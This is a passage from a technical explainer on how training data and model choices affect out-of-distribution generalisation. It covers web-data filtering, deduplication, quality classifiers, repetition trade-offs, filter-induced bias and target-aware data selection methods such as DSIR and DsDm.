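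Testing more than a hundred variations of the prompts produced no real gain in effective robustness, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the images.

This process of elimination doesn't identify which property of the distribution matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed drawings from the training set and found that coverage was much of the answer. CLIP's method is still relevant because, as Fang and colleagues note, captions remove the need for consistent class labels, which makes it much easier to assemble a large and varied training set. The method may have contributed little to robustness directly, but it gave OpenAI access to better data.

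### Language models on the same curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text. For more than 6,000 checkpoints, they plotted loss on general web text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models of different sizes trained on the same corpus fell on nearly the same curve throughout training. Changing the corpus moved the curve a long way, but it hardly moved when they changed the context length, the learning rate or even the architecture, from Llama (a transformer) to Mamba (a state-space model).

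The table gives the test losses of models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens. Lower is better.

| Training corpus | Architecture | MMLU (exam questions) | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
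| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture altered the average by at most 0.16, while changing the corpus altered it by up to 0.87. But more than half of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu is made up of web pages chosen for their educational content. On PIQA, C4 gave the lowest loss with both architectures. Much of the apparently general effect of better data is probably due to the corpus resembling the test.

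The comparison also leaves out how much compute each architecture needs. Two models with the same training loss do about equally well on the tests, but one may have needed far less compute to reach that loss. The range of optimisers was also narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues meant to compare AdamW with its close relative Adam, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge, so they excluded them.

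### Seven years of recipes and corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published an attempt to measure the effects of data and model changes on the same scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl. The researchers trained all 49 combinations from scratch with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations each and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They also measured how scores rose with compute, using five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and at least three seeds. Every run used the same tokeniser and context length, and the researchers searched for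 the best model size for each budget.

They expressed improvements as compute-efficiency multipliers. Suppose a model trained on an old corpus scores 40 after 10¹⁹ operations, and a model trained with the same recipe on a new corpus reaches 40 after 2 × 10¹⁸. The new corpus has a multiplier of 5 because it takes a fifth of the compute to reach the same score.

At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, so about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations on the new corpus achieved the same result as 10¹⁹ on the old one. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7.

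Multipliers can magnify small errors in a score. If a score rises by only 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 2 points changes the multiplier by a factor of ten. For instance, the GPT-NeoX recipe ranked behind the older GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, even though it had a lower loss on held-out educational text. The researchers suspected noise in the benchmarks. They also warned that their error bars for the recipes were too small, because they had tuned little apart from the learning rate.

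The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. The other 12% includes both noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once.

The multipliers suggest more overlap than the 88% figure does. If the savings were independent, the newest recipe and corpus together would have been 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two results are compatible because effects can add up in score without multiplying in compute when the curves have different slopes. But on these figures, a team that already had the 2025 corpus would have saved little compute by also adopting the 2025 recipe.

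The experiments were too small to show that model work mattered a third as much as data work over those years. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens takes a hundred times as much compute as the largest of them. The corpus multiplier might shrink at larger scales, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models with enough compute can benefit from text that filters remove. The recipe multiplier might grow, because some of the recipe changes, such as extra normalisation layers, mainly help large runs.

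*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Beren, 2026) argues that much architecture research removes obstacles to larger runs, and objects to the common view that it is a search for tweaks that slightly lower the loss. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), for example, many optimisers, including simple gradient descent with momentum, fail at large scale, and large runs became feasible only with Adam.

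An efficiency multiplier compares recipes at a budget that all of them can use, so it misses the benefit of a change that makes larger runs possible. This is a serious omission if most progress comes from larger runs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and estimated that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Some of that compute required only more money, but large runs also have to remain stable. Both sets of results fit the view in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress might be due to better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of model changes that matter more as compute grows.

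The 12.0 may also be a poor measure of OOD generalisation. OLMES is OOD only in the weak sense that multiple-choice quizzes look different from web pages. The experiment did not remove the quizzes' subject matter from any corpus. Some recent corpora also owe part of their advantage to classifiers trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. If their builders measured performance on similar quizzes, OLMES is closer to a development task than to a held-out one.

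The Pile shows how much a dataset's ranking depends on the choice of test. It combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it scored well below those trained on OpenWebText. The researchers said this was because little of this material helps with general-knowledge questions in English. The Pile might have ranked above OpenWebText on a test about patents.

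### The same data, different generalisation

The case for changing the model depends on inductive bias, a learning method's preference among the solutions that fit the training data.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. If every cat in the training photographs sits in the middle, the network can still detect a cat's ears in a corner, whereas a network with separate parameters for each position has learned nothing about cats in corners. A team could get a similar result by shifting the training images at random. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as feature removal, because it stops the model from relying on whatever the team varies. The convolutional architecture treats positions alike in every image, including kinds of image that the training set lacks. Shifting the images needs no new architecture, but the model has to learn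 from examples that position doesn't matter, and may not apply this to unfamiliar objects.

Optimisers have inductive biases too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. The gradient for a matrix of parameters can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of the gradient in each direction. SGD moves the parameters in proportion to USVᵀ, so strong directions dominate. Muon replaces USVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

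In a simplified linear network, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to start learning a pattern of strength s, while a simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √s to learn it fully. A pattern a quarter as strong takes gradient descent four times as long to start learning, but takes simplified Muon half as long to finish. Gradient descent therefore learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all together. Dragutinović and colleagues suspected that Muon would be more likely to learn related cases separately and miss the rule behind them.

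One experiment used a small transformer and the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. Each training sequence moved around the circle by a fixed step, so a step of 3 starting from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training steps were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the held-out step was −2. The training data therefore included steps of 1 and 3 in both directions, but a step of 2 only forwards. The model trained with SGD predicted the unseen step −2 nearly as well as the familiar step 2. The model trained with Muon on the same data did poorly on −2.

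A second experiment trained a linear network to perform one simple mapping between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format pairs. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 pairs perfectly, but only the SGD model gave correct answers on the other 35. More data from the same 14 pairs would not have helped simplified Muon, because it already had zero error on them.

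Which optimiser does better depends on whether the strongest pattern in the training data still holds in the new conditions. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained models on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD's best accuracy was higher than Muon's, because the models trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because the SGD models then relied mainly on the pixel. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) likewise found that Adam generalised better than SGD on several datasets with misleading correlations.

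These are toy experiments, and nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD. They do not contradict *LLMs on the Line*, which compared similar optimiser settings and mostly reported average losses. An average over familiar benchmarks could stay the same while a model gained or lost the ability to apply a particular rule to a new case. Dragutinović and colleagues also tried to repair Muon's failure on the circle task, and found that changing the order in which the model learned its weights helped, while changing the order of the training data didn't.

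### When to change which

Changing the data is the better choice when a team can name the new condition and obtain examples of it, as with drawings for CLIP. It also looks promising when models with quite different architectures make the same mistakes after training on the same corpus. When a team has far more text than it can train on, it can replace poor text with better text without training for longer.

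Changing the model makes more sense when examples of the new cases are unavailable but the team knows a rule they will follow, such as that an object's position does not matter. It is also worth trying when fine-tuning makes a strong pretrained model worse on new conditions, because averaging its parameters from before and after fine-tuning requires no new data. Better data will not fix instability or a lack of memory that prevents a larger run.

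When the choice is unclear, the team can train four small models, one for each combination of old or new data with the old or new method, and test them on a development task that represents the new condition. Suppose the original combination scores 40, new data alone raises this to 46, the new method alone to 43, and both together to 55. The changes add 6 and 3 points separately, so 6 of the 15 points gained come from combining them, and testing either change alone would have missed this extra gain. However, the estimate of the extra gain combines four noisy scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single run. With the run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points that Magnusson and colleagues found for some datasets, the standard error would be 4 points. The team would need two runs of each combination for an extra gain of 6 points to exceed two standard errors.

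## Filtering a large pool of data

The web supplies far more text than any training run can use, so a team changing its training data usually starts by discarding most of that text. A typical pipeline extracts the text from raw web pages, applies simple rules, removes duplicates, scores the remaining documents for quality and keeps those above a threshold. This filtering clearly improves models on standard tests, but it removes some kinds of text much more than others, and the removed text may include subjects and styles that matter in new conditions.

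### From web pages to text

Raw web pages come as HTML, the markup that a browser turns into a visible page. An extraction program is meant to keep the main text and drop the menus, advertisements and code. It can easily ruin a table by deleting it or by running the cells together so that the rows are indistinguishable, and no later step can restore a table lost this way. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, found that the choice of extractor changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, and by up to 3 points on HumanEval, a programming test.

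Heuristic rules come next, and they take little enough compute to run on every page. Mohri and colleagues applied several standard ones to a random sample of Common Crawl. Their stop-word rule keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The repetition rule removes pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases.

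| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| English-language rule alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

If the three individual rules removed pages independently of one another, they would together leave about 6% of the text. The full set of rules leaves 13%, so many pages must fail more than one rule. For instance, a page in Turkish fails both the English rule and the stop-word rule.

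Filtering rules written for ordinary prose can discard useful technical text, because a page of Python code or algebra may contain few stop words and many repeated lines.

### Removing duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a hash of each document, a short number that is the same whenever the text is the same, and keeps one document per hash. This method misses copies that differ only in a date, so most pipelines also look for near duplicates.

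For text, the usual method is MinHash. Let A and B be the sets of five-word sequences in two documents. Their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long. MinHash instead applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and records the smallest result. Two documents have the same minimum if the sequence with the smallest hash in either document occurs in both, and the probability of this is J. The program repeats the procedure with many hash functions and sorts the minima into b groups of r. It then flags two documents as likely duplicates if they agree on every minimum in at least one group, which happens with probability

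1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 14 groups of 8, the method flags 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, so it can find two pictures of the same object or two paraphrases of the same paragraph. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this for an image generator released in 2022. It grouped hundreds of millions of images into clusters and looked for near duplicates only within each cluster. In a test on part of the data, searching within a single set of 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and repeating the search with five different clusterings found 97%.

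Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Earlier models had sometimes reproduced training images, mostly simple graphics with many near copies, and OpenAI found no case of this after deduplication. The engineers had worried about losing useful variation. One group of near duplicates showed the same clock at different times, which might teach a model to tell the time. But human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated images. This is good evidence that the redundancy did more harm than good overall, though it doesn't show whether the model got worse at telling the time.

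Removing duplicates lets a team choose how often the model sees each text, even if the team then trains on the remaining data several times. Accidental copies are very uneven, since a cookie notice may appear a million times and a good essay once. There can be many duplicates even in datasets that other teams have already prepared. For example, Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the Marin project removed 2.13 trillion of 25.25 trillion tokens as duplicates.

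Deduplication can also change whom a dataset represents. Semantic deduplication of image-caption data greatly reduces training costs with little loss of performance, but *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that it could worsen social biases in the trained model, and modified the algorithm to reduce the effect.

### What a quality score measures

The most common quality filter is a small classifier trained to tell positive examples, which the team building the dataset considers good, from negative examples, which are often random web pages. FastText, a popular choice, represents a document by the average of learned vectors for its words and short phrases. This makes it fast enough to filter trillions of tokens, but it can barely detect whether an argument makes sense.

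With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ideal classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing x from the positive and negative collections. Ranking documents by this score is the same as ranking them by p₊/p₋. A document therefore scores well if it is more typical of the positives than of the negatives, whether or not it is true, clear or useful. With Wikipedia articles as positives, a dull encyclopaedic paragraph about bicycle gears will probably outscore an expert's chatty forum post on how to repair them. With highly rated forum answers as positives, the order may reverse.

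This helps to explain a puzzling result. According to Mohri and colleagues, Saada and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text that people consider high-quality. If the classifier simply identified good text, both should improve. Leo Gao had found in 2021 that aggressive filtering could hurt performance, and suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

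Perplexity is another quality score. The team trains a reference model on text it trusts, computes each document's perplexity under that model, and discards documents that score high. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the model's average loss in bits per token, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. This score also measures resemblance to chosen text. It penalises any text the reference model predicts poorly, which includes gibberish and good writing in a dialect rare in the trusted text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity and deduplication filters on a noisy dataset and a cleaner one, and concluded that filtering mainly helps with noisy data.

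A team can also ask a large language model to grade pages against written criteria. Grading the whole web this way takes a lot of compute, so developers usually have the large model grade a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the grades. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, was built this way. The criteria are explicit, but the classifier still learns whatever surface features best predict the grades.

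Filtering by any of these scores can raise the share of test questions in the training data. Quiz pages and worked exam answers look educational, so a filter may keep most of them while it discards most of the web. If it keeps 60% of such pages and 10% of everything else, their share of the corpus rises about sixfold. *Gaperon* (Godey et al., 2026) reported this kind of effect; in Common Crawl's words, "neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination". Searching for copies of the test is therefore important after filtering as well as before.

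### A contest with a fixed training recipe

Filters were hard to compare until 2024 because every team used its own model and training settings. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a contest that began that year, held these constant and let entrants change only the data, which they could filter, deduplicate or mix as they liked. It supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl, standard training recipes for models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests for scoring the trained models.

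The organisers' main finding from their own experiments was that filtering with a model is the key to a good training set. They built their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by applying heuristic rules, deduplication and a fastText classifier, which left about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on the MMLU exam questions, 6.6 points above the best earlier model trained on open data, and took 40% less compute to train.

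Because the recipe was fixed, this is strong evidence that filtering matters. It is weaker evidence that the filter picks out generally good text, because the classifier's positive examples were instructions paired with responses and popular answers from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". The filter therefore favoured text that reads something like a helpful answer to a question. Such text helps a model answer questions, which is largely how the contest scored models. Filtering data for a model that has to interpret legal contracts or follow a conversation in Jamaican Patois might have required quite different positive examples.

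### Replacing the pipeline with a language model

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) replaces both text extraction and filtering with a language model. The model reads a page's raw HTML along with a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

This method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline from the same pool of Common Crawl pages, and 1.3 times as many as the pipeline behind Nemotron-CC, a later and larger web corpus from NVIDIA. Models trained on its data, with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, achieved up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte on two test suites than models trained on either of the other datasets. Bits per byte is the total loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Unlike loss per token, it doesn't depend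 on how a tokeniser splits the words.

The gain in quantity is surprising because stricter filters usually improve quality by discarding more text. It suggests that DCLM's pipeline removes much text that would have been useful if it had been extracted better or assessed more carefully.

Running a large language model over the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to copy its behaviour: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model (a type of transformer suited to classifying text) with 68 million. In a cascade, faster models can handle the easy pages and leave fewer for slower ones. Liang's cascade agreed with the language model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. It then produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

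The cascade agrees with the language model on 94.6% of pages, but its error rate may be higher among the pages worth keeping. Suppose the language model would keep 20 of every 100 pages, and half of the 5.4 disagreements are pages that the cascade wrongly discards. The cascade then loses 2.7 of the 20 good pages, or about one in seven. If small models make most of their mistakes on unusual pages, which seems likely, most of the lost pages would be about rare subjects.

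The cascade nevertheless did better than the original, lowering the best bits per byte of the two larger models by a further 5.3–9.1%. Perhaps it needed little enough compute to process more pages, which would have reduced repetition. Good average results evidently do not require perfect agreement with the large model.

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ReScraper*, using a single model with 600 million parameters. They trained it on the outputs of three larger models to extract a page's main text and then keep the text unchanged, remove noise from it, delete the page, or rewrite the text if it was informative but badly written. Models trained on the resulting data scored 3.8–4.7% higher, in relative terms, on DCLM's core tests than those trained on the strongest competing dataset. The improvement held at all three model sizes, from 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

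A written specification is attractive for OOD use because a team can change it directly. The team can ask for repair manuals or transcripts of regional speech without first collecting thousands of examples. But the published comparisons measure average results on test suites, so they don't show how reliably a language model would follow such a request on rare material.

### How strict to be

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. If the training budget is large, the model then has to train on the same text many times.

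Muennighoff and colleagues measured the cost of this repetition by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. They estimated the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here R* is a constant that they found to be about 15. When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. For example, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of 16U.

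A pool of 1 trillion tokens could be filtered strictly, keeping 10%, filtered loosely, keeping 50%, or left unfiltered. The table gives the effective number of tokens D′ for each option under two training budgets, with the number of passes in brackets.

| Share kept | Unique tokens | Budget of 1 trillion | Budget of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 trillion | 0.78 trillion (10) | 1.60 trillion (100) |
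| 50% | 0.5 trillion | 0.98 trillion (2) | 5.89 trillion (20) |
| 100% | 1 trillion | 1.00 trillion (1) | 7.77 trillion (10) |

With a budget of 1 trillion tokens, the looser filter supplies 27% more effective text. The strict filter is still better if each of its tokens is worth at least 1.27 tokens from the looser set, and a good filter might well achieve this. With a budget of 10 trillion, each token would have to be worth about 3.7, which would be hard to achieve. With 100 billion or less, no text needs repeating, so any improvement in quality favours the strict filter.

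The example treats quality as a simple multiplier, and the formula probably overestimates how well the strict filter performs at 100 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues say the formula does not model the possibility that extra epochs make a model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also warns that extra epochs can harm a model through overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text at the expense of general patterns.

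Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, criticised most filtering methods for using the same quality threshold regardless of how much compute the training run will use. Working with image-caption data, they divided a pool by quality and estimated how useful each part was and how fast its value fell with repetition. They combined these estimates to predict the accuracy of a model trained on any combination of the parts. A team can use these predictions to lower its threshold as its compute budget grows.

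NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC shows the same trade-off in real datasets. *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 1 trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with the corpus's high-quality subset than with DCLM's data. The full corpus only matched DCLM on MMLU, but it has four times as many unique real tokens. NVIDIA recommends the full corpus for long runs and used it in a 15-trillion-token run. The resulting model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU and by 0.5 points on average across ten tasks. The comparison with Llama is weaker evidence, since the two models differed in more than their web data.

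### Whether to filter at all

Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens, or on one of the five filtered versions above, until further epochs stopped helping. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat the looser filters, but at 330 million or more it eventually beat all five. The tests measured loss on three collections of fairly clean English, which should, if anything, have favoured the filtered data.

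This result is partly due to the sample's size. DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little to train on. But the unfiltered text also beat the 190 million tokens left by the English rule, and most of what that rule removed was presumably in other languages.

In larger samples, the researchers found that unfiltered text took longer to catch up. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it outperformed text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predicted that unfiltered text would perform better at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. If the run made four passes over the pool, the usual 6ND approximation implies a model with more than 100 trillion parameters.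 For now, teams that train on English web text should filter it.

Their explanation for the trend is more useful than the date. A small model does not have room for everything, so irrelevant text competes with relevant text, while a large model can learn both separately. They proved a version of this for a linear model that has to learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. The number of independent patterns the model can store is its rank, r. If r is at least the number of tasks, the model learns them all perfectly, apart from noise. If r is smaller, the best possible model has to give something up. In the simplest case, where the outputs do not overlap either, leaving out task i adds

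pᵢ × sᵢ

to the average error, where pᵢ is how often the task occurs and sᵢ is the size of the error when it does. The best small model therefore omits tasks that are rare or have small errors. Removing irrelevant text helps because it makes room for the rest, and including a few examples of a rare task may achieve nothing if the model is too small to learn it.

To test how junk data affects a model, Mohri and colleagues added either random strings of letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled to the sample. The smallest models got worse. A 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they made up eight ninths of the data, and even then its loss was still falling. Shuffled documents may help because they keep related words near each other, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital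 of France.

False statements are different. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn that claim. They used GPT-5-mini to check web documents related to questions in four MMLU subjects, including astronomy and world religions, and found that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. The study was small and covered well-documented subjects. On topics where most web pages are wrong or out of date, filtering for accuracy might help even a very large model.

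### When a filter changes something else

A filter that removes data for one reason may also change the dataset in other ways. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. The engineers set the thresholds to catch nearly every such image, which meant also removing many harmless ones. To check the effect of filtering, they trained one model on the filtered images and another on the unfiltered ones.

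The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model had produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. The likely cause was that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations for the next version of the system.

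OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its engineers trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to predict which dataset an image came from. They then gave each image the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Suppose the original dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs now make up a third of the remaining images. For a dog, the classifier's probability for "unfiltered" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

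The classifier has to be fairly weak, because a powerful one might learn the exact rule that the filter used, and OpenAI wanted it to pick up only broad categories that the filter had affected. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias.

Reweighting can only use the data the filter kept. In the example, each remaining dog counts twice, but the model still sees half as many different dogs per cat as in the original data. If the filter had removed every greyhound, reweighting the other dogs would not replace them.

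Filtering can also weaken a model's abilities. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares image generators trained on a deduplicated dataset and on a version that had gone through an additional filter, with the same architecture and training settings. The filter made the images worse overall, and the score for writing legible text in an image fell from 0.52 to 0.12, presumably because the filter had removed many pictures that contained words. The developers dropped the filter and kept the broader data.

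### Rare subjects, dialects and conditions

These side effects are more serious when a model is used out of distribution, because its developers might not test for the skill that the filter removes. For example, a pool of 10 million pages might include 1,000 in a regional dialect. If a quality filter keeps 10% of all pages but only 2% of the dialect pages, the remaining million pages include 20 in the dialect, whereas a random sample of the same size would include about 100. The filter has still improved the corpus on average, so if no benchmark uses the dialect, all the developers' benchmark scores may rise despite the loss.

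The CLIP experiment on drawings is direct evidence that this can happen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only natural images, in effect filtering for photographs. This slightly raised accuracy on natural images but more than halved it on renditions, so a team that tested only on photographs would have adopted the filter.

Ordinary quality filters are rarely that selective, but they consistently remove some kinds of data more than others. For example, filters that use CLIP to score how well images match their captions tend to keep more material from Western countries and to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates. Some of these groups are already scarce in the unfiltered data, and filtering makes them scarcer.

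One remedy is to judge documents against others of their own kind. *UberWeb* (2026) describes this approach for languages and reports that curating each one separately reduced the interference between them. The resulting 20-trillion-token corpus was part of the pretraining data for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. Setting a separate threshold for each category works when somebody has thought of the category and a classifier can recognise it, which is more likely for Portuguese than for an unnamed local dialect.

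Teams can also search the data they discarded for useful text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) labelled documents in the lower quality tiers of a web corpus along several dimensions, trained a separate model on the text with each label, and compared these models with one trained on unfiltered text. These trial runs used 42.8 billion tokens and two random seeds each. The study then tested combinations of only the most promising labels, which took far less compute than testing every combination. This method can recover good documents that a single quality score ranks too low, but it still measures value by loss on the answers to a set of benchmark questions.

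The simplest way to prepare for conditions that nobody has identified in advance is to include some text that has gone through deduplication and safety filters but not quality scoring. If such text makes up 5% of the training tokens, it should lower a large model's average performance only slightly, and rare material will at least have a chance of appearing. A team should also look at a random sample of what each filter removes, sorted by language, subject and website, because they can't tell what is missing from benchmark scores alone.

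## Choosing examples when the target tasks are known

A quality filter applies the same standard whatever the model is for. A team that knows what its model will do, and has some examples of that task, can look for training data that helps with it in particular. The ideal choice of k examples from a pool is the set S that gives the trained model the lowest average loss on the target:

S* = argmin E[ℓ(x; model trained on S)], over all sets S of size k, with x drawn from the target task.

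Nobody can find this set by trial and error, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100 and each would need its own training run. Practical methods replace the loss with something easier to compute. DSIR compares a document's words with the target's, DsDm predicts how each example will affect the target loss, and OPUS uses the effect of the next training step.

### Matching the target's words

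Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR) is the simplest of the three. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. List each document's words and pairs of adjacent words (its n-grams), hash each one into one of 10,000 buckets, and count how many land in each bucket.
2. Estimate how often each bucket j occurs in a sample of the target, p(j), and in the pool, q(j).
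3. Give each document the weight w = ∏ (p(j)/q(j))^z(j), where z(j) is the document's count for bucket j.
4. Draw k documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Suppose the target is medical abstracts. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore word pairs and consider only three words.

| Word | Share of target | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| trial | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2 |
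| dose | 0.3% | 0.05% | 6 |
| match | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

A document consisting of "trial" and "dose" has a weight of 2 × 6 = 12, and one consisting of "trial" and "match" has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1. If DSIR draws one of the two, it picks the medical document with probability 12/13, or 92%.

An ideal quality classifier ranks documents by the same kind of ratio. DSIR samples in proportion to the ratio, so it can still select less typical documents, whereas a threshold on the classifier's score removes them all. This difference may be small in practice. A document's weight is the product of the ratios for its n-grams, so a document with hundreds of n-grams can easily have a weight thousands of times larger than another's, and sampling is then similar to taking the highest-ranked documents.

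DSIR needs little compute. It selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores. Xie and colleagues tested it on eight classification tasks, two each from computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. For each task, they selected 25 million passages, pretrained RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, further on them, and then fine-tuned it on the task. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.2 without the extra pretraining, 82.6 with random passages, 83.5 with data that experts had chosen and 83.8 with DSIR. But taking the passages that a classifier scored highest gave 83.7, so the sampling step added almost nothing here.

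They also fine-tuned each model on the seven tasks it was not meant for. When the passages were selected for the other task in the same field, the average was 82.9, slightly better than random selection. When they were selected for a task in a different field, it was 81.2, worse than no extra pretraining. Using the worst choice of target for each task lowered F1 by 6% on average.

### Predicting each example's effect

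Text can resemble a task without helping a model to do it. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, therefore tried to predict the target loss from the list of examples in the training set. Their predictor, called a datamodel, is linear. For a target example x,

predicted loss on x = Σ θₓ(i), over all training examples i in S

where θₓ(i) is the estimated effect of including example i. If θₓ(i) is −0.002, adding that example should lower the loss on x by 0.002. DsDm averages these effects over the target examples and keeps the k training examples with the lowest averages.

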